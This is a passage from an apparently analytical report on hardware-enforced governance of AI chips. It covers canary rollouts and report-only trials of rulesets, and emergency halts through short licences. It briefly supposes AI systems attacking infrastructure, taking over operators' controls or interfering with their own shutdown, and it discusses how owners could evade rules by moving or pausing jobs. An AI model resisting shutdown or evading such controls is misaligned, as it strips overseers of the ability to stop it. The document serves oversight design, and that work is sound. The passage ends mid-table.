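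On a governed chip, a narrow override would restore only the previous ruleset, renumbered so that the version counter would accept it, and only until a fixed date. If three dishonest holders misused it, owners would get a few weeks under rules that every approver had once accepted. If the holders misused a full unlock, the chips would have no rules at all, and before the rules were restored an owner might install something that permanently blocked them.

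The narrow override can't fix as much. Restoring the previous ruleset won't help if the fault is in older firmware, such as a clock that overflows on a certain date, or if the licence service has lost its signing keys. In the second case, the holders could instead grant a fixed allowance, such as one more week under the current rules. Three signatures out of five seem reasonable for either limited power. A full unlock should need at least as many signatures as an ordinary update, even though this would make it unavailable in some emergencies.

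### What an override can't restore

No override can repair a chip whose tamper response has blown its antifuses. A chip that has only erased its secret keys can't be recovered with an override either, because it can no longer prove which chip it is and so can't safely receive an override meant for particular devices.

A fault in the permanent start-up code could be just as final, because every remote repair depends on that code to receive and check the image. If the code rejected every valid signature, the chip would never load a repair image, even if the BMC delivered a correct one. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the code small and testing recovery on finished chips before they ship, but they can't correct the code afterwards.

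## Testing a restrictive rule on a small part of the fleet first

Some faults that could lock a governed chip can't be repaired remotely, so it matters how many chips receive a faulty update before somebody notices. Large internet companies have used staged rollouts for years and have published figures on how well these work. But they detect faulty updates by checking for failed work on the "canaries", the first machines to receive an update, and a restrictive rule is meant to make some work fail.

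### What large operators have measured

In 2015, Facebook's engineers were changing its live settings thousands of times a day. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes automatic validators, a review like the one for code, and sandbox tests for changes to the website itself. A canary service then tried the change on live servers. In one example, it used 20 servers first and then a full cluster of thousands, and compared them with unchanged servers on measures such as how often users clicked. The tests took about ten minutes, and the change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers within about 15 seconds.

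*Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the same study by Continuous Delivery 2.0, reports that configuration was still involved in 16 per cent of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months. In one case, a change caused crashes after an engineer ignored its failed canary test.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a more elaborate system at Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure sends an update to a test environment, then to canary and pilot groups, and then to progressively busier regions. It has more than 300 rollouts a day, and machines also fail for unrelated reasons, so it is hard to work out which update caused which fault. Azure's monitoring software, also called Gandalf, forecasts the normal number of each type of fault from the past 30 days and flags large departures. It treats a fault as evidence against every component updated on that machine shortly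 beforehand, and as evidence in favour of any component updated only afterwards. It also checks whether the faults are concentrated on machines that received the update. A fast analysis covers the hour after each update, and a slower one covers up to 30 days.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. About 92 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it stopped 99.2 per cent of suspicious rollouts before they reached production. Microsoft also reports that Gandalf caught every bad rollout (100 per cent recall), but by this it means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through.

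The reported recall of 99.8 per cent for Azure's management services looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two were false, and it missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 bad deployments, or about 95 per cent. The higher figure seems to be the share of all deployments in which it did not miss a problem.

Newer figures come mostly from Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year of work cut the false-positive rate of the company's deployment checks from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. *Limiting the Blast Radius*, an article from the @Scale engineering conference series, describes a test that applies a new setting to one randomly chosen data-centre region for ten minutes. The test had prevented at least half a dozen major outages, but at the start of 2024 only about 5 per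 cent of Meta's 100,000 or more daily configuration changes went through it. That share passed 15 per cent within months. The two outages that made the news that year both came from changes that had skipped the test, much like the faulty updates at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

Firmware updates take much longer to roll out than changes to settings. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes Meta's experience with a network card it designed itself. Ordinary maintenance takes servers out of service in batches and needs about 60 days at best to update 90 per cent of them. Meta finished one release in under four weeks by using a tool that picked out the right servers. Updating a guarantee processor's firmware might take about as long, although a ruleset could probably be loaded without moving work off the server.

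*Learning from Change* (2026) counts 175,000 production changes at one company in a year and links about 2.4 per cent of them to a significant incident. If each ruleset carried the same risk, an authority that issued one a month would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one incident in a given year. Rulesets would presumably get more scrutiny than the average change, and few of the company's incidents can have resembled a fleet-wide lockdown.

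### How many chips a canary group needs

If a fault hits each device independently with probability p, a test group of n devices contains at least one affected device with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a fault that hits 1 device in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has only a 9.5 per cent chance of including an affected device. A 95 per cent chance requires about 3/p devices, which is about 30,000 for this fault.

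Facebook's first stage of 20 servers could reliably reveal only faults that affect at least one server in seven. That is enough to catch a change that crashes every server, and the second stage, with thousands of servers, could find rarer faults.

The number of accelerators needed in the test group depends on how rare the fault is, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. In the example fleet, 30,000 accelerators would fill three data centres and make up 0.6 per cent of the total. Finding a fault that hits 1 in 100,000 would take a group of 300,000, but that fault would disable only about 50 accelerators if it reached the whole fleet, so it is hardly worth testing for in this way.

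These figures hold only if someone recognises that the new ruleset caused the first failure. Suppose 1 accelerator in 1,000 fails during the test for unrelated reasons. A group of 30,000 would have about 30 ordinary failures, give or take five or six, and the faulty ruleset would add three. Detecting the fault 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would take a group of about 1.1 million accelerators.

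The guarantee processor could remove most of this noise by recording a reason for every block. Ordinary hardware failures would then no longer be counted, and 30,000 would be enough again. This wouldn't work if the ruleset crashed the guarantee processor before it could record a reason.

### Which chips it needs

A large test group can still miss a fault if it doesn't include the machines the fault affects. In one of Azure's cases, an update script skipped one hardware revision of a network card, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Machines crashed 24 to 72 hours later. In another case, a fault appeared in only one region, in the south of France, because another component there was incompatible. Li and colleagues say that such compatibility problems were among the most common that Gandalf caught.

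A change elsewhere in a system can expose an old fault, as happened with Meta's network card. The card's firmware could never handle oversized packets while a server was starting up over the network. Nobody noticed until a fleet-wide configuration change caused a health-checking service to send such packets. About 3 per cent of the cards then failed to start their servers, and engineers took three weeks to find the cause. *From ASIC to Fleet* recommends testing combinations of firmware, driver and operating-system versions, because a fault may lie in how they interact.

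For governed chips, the workload matters as well. Four chip models, three firmware versions and five kinds of workload make 60 combinations. Testing 30,000 accelerators in each combination would take 1.8 million, more than a third of the example fleet. Testing 300 in each would take 18,000, and would give the authority a 95 per cent chance of finding any given fault that affects at least 1 per cent of the accelerators in a combination. The authority would have to rely on the later, larger stages to find rarer faults.

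More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of the 60 combinations had a 1 per cent chance of raising one, the authority would halt a good ruleset 45 per cent of the time. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* gives a similar hypothetical in which a safe change passes three unreliable checks 86 per cent of the time but passes six only 23 per cent of the time. Leaving out the worst of the six raises the pass rate from 23 to 76 per cent. Meta finds its worst checks by running them on a setting that no service reads, so every alarm must be false. An authority could do much the same by reissuing the current ruleset under a new number and counting the alarms.

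Scattering the canary chips thinly across the fleet is dangerous when accelerators work together in large training runs. Suppose that all 5 million accelerators are working in runs of 10,000, and that one blocked chip stops its whole run. If the authority picked 1,000 accelerators at random, about 86 per cent of the 500 runs would contain at least one of them. A bad ruleset on 0.02 per cent of the chips could then stop most of the fleet's work.

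Whole clusters are therefore a better test unit than single chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives another reason, arguing that accelerators with different firmware can corrupt a shared training run without any visible error, though it doesn't measure how often this happens. However, 10,000 accelerators on one job test only one workload, so they are much less informative than the formula suggests.

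### When the rule is supposed to block work

Gandalf lets developers weight each type of fault, so they can discount failures they expect. An operating-system update always restarts machines, for example, so developers can set the weight of restarts to zero during the update. An authority could set its canary test to ignore blocked jobs in the same way, but the test would then miss the most important mistake to catch, a rule that blocks jobs it should allow.

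The authority needs to know which blocks to expect. A procedure might go like this:

1. Before the release, people who did not write the ruleset work out from the agreed policy which jobs at the canary sites it should block.
2. The authority plants test jobs with known answers. Some are plainly lawful, some fall just inside the limit and some just outside it.
3. The canary sites install the ruleset, and operators start new jobs as well as continuing old ones.
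4. Each guarantee processor records which jobs it blocks and which part of the ruleset applied.
5. The authority compares the predicted and actual blocks job by job.
6. The rollout stops if a chip blocks a planted lawful job, lets a planted forbidden job run, or blocks more than a few jobs that nobody predicted.

The first step needs people who did not write the ruleset, because a prediction derived from the ruleset would repeat its mistakes. CrowdStrike's validator approved the faulty file for this reason. The authority could also use a report-only trial, in which the rule records what it would block but lets the work continue.

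Operators may not want to reveal their jobs in advance. An operator could instead make its own list of predictions and publish only a hash of it before the release. It could not then change the list later, and it would have to reveal the details only in a dispute.

New jobs matter in the third step because some rules may apply only when a job starts. In Meta's podcast *Configurations* (2026), two of the company's engineers describe settings that a service reads only at start-up. A canary that doesn't restart the service can miss a fault in such a setting, so Meta forces restarts in some tests. Similarly, an authority that watched only training runs already in progress could approve a rule that blocked every new one.

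Planting a test job is difficult when the rule limits very large training runs. If 1,000 accelerators each ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they would take almost eight years to reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The authority could test with a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> instead, which they would reach in about four minutes, but this would not reveal a typing error in the real limit. A better test would start the chip's operation counter just below 10<sup>26</sup>. The chip would need a test mode that allows this, and designers would have to make sure that an owner couldn't use it to set the counter back.

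### A hundred wrong blocks

Because forbidden jobs are rare, a rule that wrongly blocks only a small share of lawful jobs can still block more lawful jobs than forbidden ones. Suppose the canary sites run 100,000 jobs, of which 20 break the rule. The rule blocks all 20, and it wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the 99,980 lawful jobs, or about 100. About 100 of the 120 blocked jobs are therefore errors.

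| Lawful jobs wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks | All blocks | Share of blocks that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 100 | About 120 | 83% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | About 30 | 33% |
| 0.001% | About 1 | About 21 | 5% |

In the first row, anyone who expected 20 blocks would see that 120 was too many. In the second, they might attribute 30 blocks to chance, since a random count that averages 20 typically varies by four or five. A job-by-job comparison would still reveal the ten blocks that nobody predicted. It would also reveal the error if a ruleset blocked exactly 20 jobs but all of them were the wrong ones.

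Running test jobs that are known to be lawful can help measure how often the rule wrongly blocks such jobs. If the chips block none of 3,000 test jobs, the true error rate for jobs of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.001 per cent would take 300,000 test jobs, which is feasible if they are small. But real customers will run kinds of jobs that the test's designers didn't think of.

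The number of wrongly blocked jobs may also understate the damage, because one of them could be a training run on thousands of accelerators. Long jobs are especially at risk if the chip checks them repeatedly. If each hourly check had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a job, a 30-day run would have a 51 per cent chance of being stopped.

An unpredicted block may be correct, because the operator may have been hiding a forbidden job. If a single unpredicted block stopped the rollout, an operator who disliked the rule could run such a job on purpose and protest when the chip blocked it. The procedure therefore requires a threshold and a quick review for unpredicted blocks of customers' jobs. One wrong result on a planted job is enough to stop the rollout, because the authority knows the right answer for those jobs.

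People may also explain away a real alarm. When Gandalf raised an alarm about an Azure update, the responsible team said the update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf raised another alarm at the pilot stage, and the team found that its update was the cause. Meta's engineers describe a colleague who retried a change that had caused crashes, assuming the first failure was noise. Meta's system now evaluates repeated attempts together and warns the person to stop.

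### Who goes first

Meta can test a change on a whole region because it owns more than 20 regions and can move users elsewhere if one fails. The owner of a single data centre has no such spare capacity. If a bad ruleset stops a company's training run for two weeks while its competitors keep working, the company falls behind. Testing new rules at the same sites every time would leave this risk with the companies that use those sites.

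For chips, Cloudflare's practice of starting with free customers might mean starting with universities and small companies. That would be hard on those with the least money to absorb a failure. It would also be a poor test of a rule about large training runs, because universities and small companies seldom do them.

A random draw would spread the risk more fairly. If the authority drew three of the example fleet's 500 data centres for each monthly ruleset, each site would go first about once every 14 years on average. The authority would have to draw separately for each chip model so that the group still covered all of them, and owners of rare models would be picked more often. Operators would also need a way to check that nobody had rigged the draw.

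Compensation could cover much of the remaining loss. If an accelerator-hour were worth $2 (an invented price) and a bad ruleset stopped all 30,000 canary accelerators for two weeks, the lost time would be worth about $20 million, or $4 for each accelerator in the fleet. A small levy on every owner could pay for that. A fixed fee for taking part would be safer than paying for claimed losses, which would reward operators for reporting false blocks. Neither payment would make up for a competitor releasing a model first.

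Operators could also move forbidden work to sites that don't have the new rule yet. Choosing the canary sites at the last moment would make this harder to plan, but operators could still move jobs after the sites were chosen. The authority might notice that large jobs had left the canary sites, or that chips there were blocking fewer jobs than predicted. Applying the rule to all of an operator's sites at once would stop the operator from evading it by moving jobs between them, though customers could still switch to another operator.

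An owner would often gain little from this evasion, because under the flexHEG proposals it may already be able to keep its old ruleset until the ruleset expires. Staging creates a new loophole only if it makes the authority keep the old rules valid for longer.

Dedicated test clusters would avoid most of the arguments about fairness. The authority could buy or rent 18,000 accelerators, enough for 300 in each of the 60 combinations, and nobody would lose commercial work if they locked. At 1.5 kW each, they would draw 27 MW. These clusters would be good for finding obvious faults, but KL and colleagues warn that test environments can't fully reproduce the scale, hardware mix and load of production. One of Meta's engineers recalls that the company caught a faulty change in an environment with less than 1 per cent of its real traffic. The change would have taken down most of its advertising services.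 A ruleset that passed on the test clusters would therefore still need a trial at some working data centres.

States may be the hardest to persuade to go first. A government that did so would risk its own computing capacity on a ruleset that its rivals had helped to write, and if a fault appeared, it might suspect them of putting it there deliberately. A lottery would not reassure a country that was picked twice. The approvers could instead have every state put the same share of its accelerators, say 0.6 per cent, in the first stage on the same day. No state would then go first, and a fault common to all states would affect the same proportion of each fleet. A state with its own chip designs would still be the only one testing the ruleset on them, and it alone would be affected by a fault specific to those designs.

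## Running a rule in report-only mode before it binds

In report-only mode, the guarantee processor keeps enforcing the current ruleset, but it also checks each job against the new one and records what the new one would have blocked. Because the new ruleset blocks nothing during the test, it matters much less which country or company tests it first. Browsers, mail servers, operating systems and cloud platforms already offer trials of this kind.

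### Trials in existing systems

A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the places its pages may load scripts and other material from. The browser blocks material from anywhere else, since it might be an attacker's code. If the site sends the policy in a report-only header, the browser loads everything and reports what it would have blocked. A site can enforce an old policy while testing a stricter one by sending each in its own header. A governed chip would also have to keep enforcing its current rules while testing new ones, because owners could otherwise break the current rules freely during the trial.

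Not every report means the policy is faulty. In *Why Is CSP Failing?* (2014), Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson ran report-only policies on four websites and collected more than 10 million reports. Some came from browser extensions, which add their own scripts to pages and which a site can't control.

DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail servers what to do with messages that fail its authentication checks. The settings are "none", "quarantine" and "reject". Under "none", the receiving servers treat the messages as usual and send the owner regular summaries that count messages by sending server but don't include the message text.

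SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs forbidden actions but allows them. Its log can differ from the one enforcement would produce, because a program that would have stopped when it couldn't open its first file carries on and may generate dozens more entries. Similarly, a training run that a new rule would stop on its first day could generate a month of log entries on a chip in report-only mode. The chip should count those entries as one blocked job.

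Kubernetes, which schedules programs across a cluster of servers, can warn about a breach of its security standards, log it or block it. When an administrator turns on blocking, programs already running continue and only new ones have to comply, so a first day without problems is weak evidence that the rule is harmless.

### Trials that never end

Many domains that start monitoring don't go on to block anything. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, reported in 2025 that just under half of 1.8 million leading email domains had a DMARC record, but only 7.7 per cent of the total had one set to reject failing mail. That is about one in six of those with a record. These figures don't show what share will eventually enforce, because they count a domain in its second month of monitoring the same way as one whose owner gave up years ago.

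A rule can also be enforced without restricting much. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google, 2016) examined about 26,000 distinct Content Security Policies. Only about a tenth were report-only, but an attacker could easily bypass nearly 95 per cent of the full set, mostly because the policies allowed scripts written directly into the page. Many older sites depend on such scripts. An authority that loosened a chip rule until it produced no complaints could likewise end up with a rule that restricted nothing.

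Deadlines seem to help. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies a year to move their domains to "reject", and most of the domains had moved by the deadline. Google shipped SELinux in permissive mode with Android 4.3 in 2013, enforced it for a few critical programs in the next version, and enforced it throughout Android 5.0 in 2014. The department and Google both had the power to require the change, as the authority over a governed fleet would.

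### The internet's root key, 2017 and 2018

The most closely studied case of a large fleet reporting on its own readiness is the first replacement of the internet's root key, which ICANN guards with its key ceremonies. Resolvers are the computers that look up domain names for users, and some of them check signatures on the answers, starting from a stored copy of the public root key. Once ICANN switched to a new key, a signature-checking resolver with only the old key would be unable to look up any name. The resolvers' reports had the same purpose as a report-only trial, although this was not strictly one because resolvers did not try out the new key in advance.

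ICANN published the new key in July 2017 and planned to switch to it on 11 October. Most resolver software would accept the key automatically after seeing it for 30 days. Nobody could tell from outside a resolver whether it had done so, so Duane Wessels of Verisign, which runs two of the root servers, had drafted a standard for resolvers to report which keys they trusted. The standard came out in April 2017. Wessels, writing for CircleID (2017), said he had thought this was probably too late to affect that year's change.

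Enough resolvers adopted it for their reports to cause alarm. According to Matt Larson, ICANN's vice-president of research, whose explanation is reproduced in Mitchell's *Root KSK Rollover Postponed* (2017), about 12,000 addresses had sent reports in September, and on any given day 6 to 8 per cent of those reporting had only the old key. ICANN estimated that the change could affect 750 million people, according to CircleID's report on the delay (2017). It postponed the switch two weeks before it was due, since it still trusted the old key and there was "no operational pressure to proceed".

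The share of resolvers reporting only the old key then rose to 20 per cent and began to fall only in May 2018, according to *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise to one company's VPN app, which routes users' traffic through a private connection. The app contained its own signature-checking software with a copy of the old key, so every user's device could show up as another unready resolver. The number fell sharply after the company updated the desktop version. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that other reports contradicted each other, perhaps because several machines shared an address.

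ICANN went ahead with the key change on 11 October 2018, although two days earlier about 5 per cent of reporting resolvers still had only the old key. Of the 35,719 resolvers that Müller and colleagues monitored, 970 began to fail their signature checks around the change and 747 stopped checking signatures. Some of these had probably failed for other reasons. Only 359, or 1 per cent of the total, also sent the root servers markedly more requests for the key, the expected symptom of having the wrong key. Operators fixed 218 of those within an hour.

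APNIC used a fall in the number of online advertisements loaded to estimate how many users the change had affected. It found 35 networks that had probably had trouble, including the Irish provider Eir's, and estimated that 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of internet users were affected. The planners had recommended undoing the change if it was still harming at least 0.5 per cent of users after 72 hours. At the end of October, 4 per cent of sources were still reporting that they didn't trust the new key. Resolvers that really depended on the old key could no longer have answered anyone, so most of those reports must have been wrong or come from machines that hardly anybody used.

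The reports greatly overstated the danger, but this doesn't prove that the delay was a mistake. ICANN and its partners used the extra year to contact software developers and network operators, and APNIC thinks the damage would probably have been much greater without that work. Nobody can know how the change would have gone in 2017. The delay also carried little risk because the old key was still secure. Waiting a year would be riskier for an authority whose new ruleset closed a loophole that owners were already exploiting.

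ICANN replaced the key again on 11 October 2026, and even with better tools, it was still unclear how many systems were ready. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes a different test, run through users' browsers in April, which found the new key for under 20 per cent of users whose resolvers check signatures. APNIC considered this result improbable and blamed an ambiguous error code. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* page reports no sign of widespread disruption. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports isolated failures, including some mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu Linux. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) notes that ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems four days after the change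 and plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

### Pins that browsers could not forget

HTTP public key pinning, a web security feature, had a much worse outcome. It let a website tell browsers to accept only certain public keys from it for a set period, to stop attackers with fraudulent certificates from impersonating it. The browser stored these "pins" on the user's first visit. If the site later lost its pinned keys or switched to others, the browser refused to connect until the pins expired, which could take months. The site couldn't correct the pins, because the browser would accept a correction only over the connection it was refusing.

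In October 2016 the web-design site Smashing Magazine replaced a certificate and locked out returning visitors whose browsers had stored its old pins. Attackers could also break into a site, pin a key of their own and demand a ransom for it. Few sites used the feature. Chrome removed it in 2019 and Firefox in 2020.

Pinning had a report-only mode, but a trial would not have caught a mistake like the magazine's. The pins would have matched the site's keys during the test and become wrong only when the keys changed. A ruleset that replaced the approvers' public keys with wrong ones could also pass a chip trial, since the chips would not need those keys until the next update. The approvers could guard against this by signing a harmless test file with their new private keys and having every chip in the trial verify the signature.

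### A trial for an accelerator rule

A report-only rule should not stop any work, so the whole example fleet could run it, instead of only the 0.6 per cent suggested for a canary stage. But the rule file could still crash the guarantee processor, so it should go to a canary group first and run in an isolated process.

*What to log.* For each job that the new rule would block, the chip could record:

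- the versions of the ruleset and firmware, and the chip model
- the clause that applied
- a broad type of job, such as training or serving users
- the accelerator-hours that a block would have cost

The chip would also count the jobs it checked and any errors in the check. It doesn't need to send out code, data or model weights. Operators could keep a more detailed log on site in case they wanted to dispute a result.

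Chips could attach their totals to their requests for new licences. This would avoid one of ICANN's difficulties, because each report would come from a known accelerator and the authority could see which ones had not reported. The licence service must still renew a licence when the report is missing or damaged, because otherwise a fault in the logging code could lock the fleet.

Sixty days seems a reasonable length for a report-only trial of a new kind of rule, with planted test jobs to cover the rare cases. If a type of job starts at random, once every T days on average, a trial of D days misses it entirely with probability e<sup>−D/T</sup>. A 60-day trial therefore has an 85 per cent chance of missing a job that one operator runs once a year, or about 4 per cent if 20 operators each run such a job once a year. A trial of this length would fit within the life of a three-month ruleset if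 the approvers finished the next version early, but not within the one-month lifetimes that Aarne and Petrie suggest for the first chips.

The threshold for enforcing a rule should be measured in lost computing time, not blocked jobs. ICANN set its threshold for undoing the change in users, but its readiness reports gave numbers of resolvers, so the two could not be compared directly. A chip authority might allow enforcement if wrong blocks would waste less than 0.01 per cent of accelerator-hours. In the example fleet, that is 12,000 accelerator-hours a day, or 500 accelerators running around the clock. The authority should also require reports from nearly all chips of every model, since a rare model could fail completely without affecting the average much.

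The authority should publish these conditions before the trial, along with a date by which it will enforce, revise or drop the rule. ICANN (2026) made a similar commitment for its next root-key change, which will also change the signature algorithm. It agreed to publish criteria for moving between phases after commenters objected that the plan had no criteria for adjusting the schedule. Enforcement should not begin automatically on the date, because if nobody had read the log, the failures recorded in it would become real shutdowns.

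Even a count of blocked jobs can reveal something about an operator's business, but secret sharing can combine the logs while hiding individual counts. Suppose a chip has three blocked jobs to report. It picks a random number, say 7,481, sends that to one server and sends −7,478 to another. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the chips, and adding the two sums gives the true total. (Real systems use numbers that wrap around, so that neither share reveals anything alone.) Apple and Google used a system of this type to gather statistics from COVID-19 exposure apps. The counts stay hidden only if the two servers don't pool their data, so rival states could each run one.

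A total for a single operator's data centre would still reveal that operator's count, so the servers should publish only totals that cover several operators. They could also add random noise to those totals. Noise of one or two is roughly enough to hide whether any one chip reported a block. Hiding a blocked job that ran on 10,000 chips would take noise of 10,000 or more, which would also hide many of the mistakes the trial is meant to find.

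### The gap between logging and blocking

In a trial, the guarantee processor only writes a line in a log, but under enforcement it halts the accelerator's traffic, and other software has to respond. A job scheduler, for example, might restart a blocked job every few seconds. The root-key change had a side effect of this kind. After ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, requests for the root keys at Verisign's two servers rose to more than a billion a day, from about 15 million before the switch. The planners had not foreseen the surge, which Müller and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in resolver software. Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) puts these requests at about 7 per cent of all traffic to its root servers.

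People also behave differently when nothing is blocked. A busy operator may ignore a warning that has no immediate effect, then fix the problem within an hour once work stops, as many resolver operators did, so the trial would overstate the disruption. An owner who means to break the rule has no reason to disguise the job during the trial. After enforcement starts, that owner may split the work into smaller pieces, and a stricter check written to catch the pieces could block lawful jobs that the trial had passed.

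Announcing a rule 60 days early also gives owners time to do what the rule will forbid. In that time, the 100,000 accelerators from the rollback example could complete about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice the limit in the earlier examples. The authority could enforce a looser temporary limit during the trial, but that limit would be less tested.

Short periods of real enforcement, which software companies call brownouts, would fill part of the gap. GitHub, which hosts software code, temporarily stopped accepting passwords for certain operations in June and July 2021, so that users who had missed the announcements would notice before the change became permanent in August.

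A few data centres could enforce the new rule on governed chips for ten minutes, between the report-only trial and the canary stage. Suppose the rule wrongly stopped a training run on all 10,000 accelerators at one site. If the run saved its progress every hour, it would lose half an hour of work on average, plus the ten minutes of enforcement and perhaps 20 more to restart. The total loss would be 10,000 accelerator-hours, or $20,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour. As in the canary stage, operators would need to start new jobs during the test.

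The chip's own timer should end the test and restore the old rules. If the chip had to wait for a message from the authority, a network fault could turn a ten-minute test into a long outage. The timer and the code that restores the old rules would need testing first, on chips that nobody depends on. Such a short test is also weak evidence about evasion, because an owner running a forbidden job can pause the job during the test and resume it afterwards.

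## Emergency halts and the delay of staged rollout

A report-only trial followed by a staged rollout could take two months or more. If an AI system running on governed chips began attacking hospitals or power stations, the authority would want those chips to stop within minutes, and testing the halt order first would give the attack more time. Nobody has halted a fleet of governed chips, so the evidence is mostly argument and a simple model, with some experience of emergency stops in other industries.

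### The case for minutes

In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, proposes letting an authority update the rules on chips "every 10 minutes maybe", partly to respond to an AI catastrophe. The chips could receive signed rules by one-way broadcast, which would work even at a site that lets no data out. Dalrymple also wants the authority to disclose in advance the policies under which it can stop a computation, so that it has no secret way to shut an owner down.

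An owner could block the broadcast, so halting chips within ten minutes would still depend on withholding licence renewals, and the licences would have to last only about ten minutes. Dalrymple doesn't specify what a chip should do if it misses an update.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes longer-lasting licences as a "controllable pause button". Licences could renew automatically in normal times, and the authority would refuse renewal in high-risk cases, such as when a chip has moved to a prohibited country. In its discussion of licensing, the paper warns about forged licences but not about a breakdown of the renewal service.

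Most owners would presumably obey a lawful order to stop, even if their licences had a long time left. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical hurdle to data-centre controls such as kill switches for the chips. They rate mechanisms built into the chips much lower because these don't yet have even working prototypes. Very short licences are useful mainly when an owner refuses to stop or an AI system has taken over the operators' controls.

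Speed also matters less if nobody notices the danger for days. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten tests, and only eight were caught every time.

### The American shutdown bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down a powerful AI model. It covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Defying an order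 could cost a company $20 million a day.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce the bill.

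The bill concerns models rather than chips, so an order would go to the company that runs the model, and the company could still use its accelerators for other work. The bill also isn't designed for ten-minute responses, since companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

A CyberScoop opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that a compulsory off-switch builds a point of failure into services that banks and power grids may come to depend on. The objection is fairly weak against the bill, because a company that hosts a model can already turn it off. It is much stronger against off-switches in chips, which would give outsiders a power they don't have now. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left unclear who may order a halt, what it would stop and when it would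 be justified.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls.

### One licence length, two risks

Suppose every licence lasts for a time L, and the expiry times are spread evenly across the fleet. When renewals stop, each chip has between zero and L left on its licence. After a time t, the chips that had less than t left have stopped, and they make up t/L of the fleet. This fraction is the same whether the authority ordered a halt or its renewal service crashed.

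| Licence length | Share stopped after one hour | Share stopped after one day | Time until all have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.05% | 1.1% | 90 days |
| 7 days | 0.6% | 14% | 7 days |
| 1 day | 4.2% | 100% | 1 day |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 10 minutes |

With 90-day licences, a failure as long as Cloudflare's three-hour outage of November 2025 would stop about 7,000 of the example fleet's 5 million accelerators, or about 0.14 per cent. With ten-minute licences, it would stop all of them, and so would a failure as long as Cloudflare's 25-minute outage the following month.

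Early renewal doesn't remove the conflict. If chips with ten-minute licences renew after five minutes, an outage has to last at least five minutes before it stops any chips, but an intentional halt also takes at least five minutes to stop any.

Ten-minute licences would also create 52,560 deadlines a year instead of four. If the service had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each one (an invented figure), the whole fleet would stop about five times a year. The approvers couldn't sign that often, so they would meet only to change the rules, and a machine would have to re-sign the current ruleset automatically. The machine's keys would always be online and therefore easier to steal.

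### Halt at once or test first

Once the authority has decided to halt the fleet, it can send the order everywhere immediately or test it on a canary group first. Testing could reveal a fault in the order, such as one that prevents chips from restarting when the halt ends. The intended halt causes about the same losses either way, so only the extra losses matter when comparing the two options.

Let p be the chance that the order is faulty, N the number of accelerators, c the cost of stopping one for an hour, and R the extra hours that a fault keeps them locked. The expected extra loss from an immediate halt is

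pNcR.

If the authority tests the order first, let f be the share of the fleet in the canary group, d the chance that the test reveals the fault, D the delay in hours, and h the expected harm from each hour of delay. The expected extra loss is then

pNcR(df + 1 − d) + hD.

All the inputs in these two cases are assumptions. The fleet has 5 million accelerators, each worth $2 an hour. The order has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would lock chips for an extra 72 hours. A six-hour test on a canary group of 0.6 per cent of the fleet finds 90 per cent of faults. In the slow case, a training run has broken an agreed limit but won't finish for weeks. In the fast case, AI agents are breaking into the networks of power companies.

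| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
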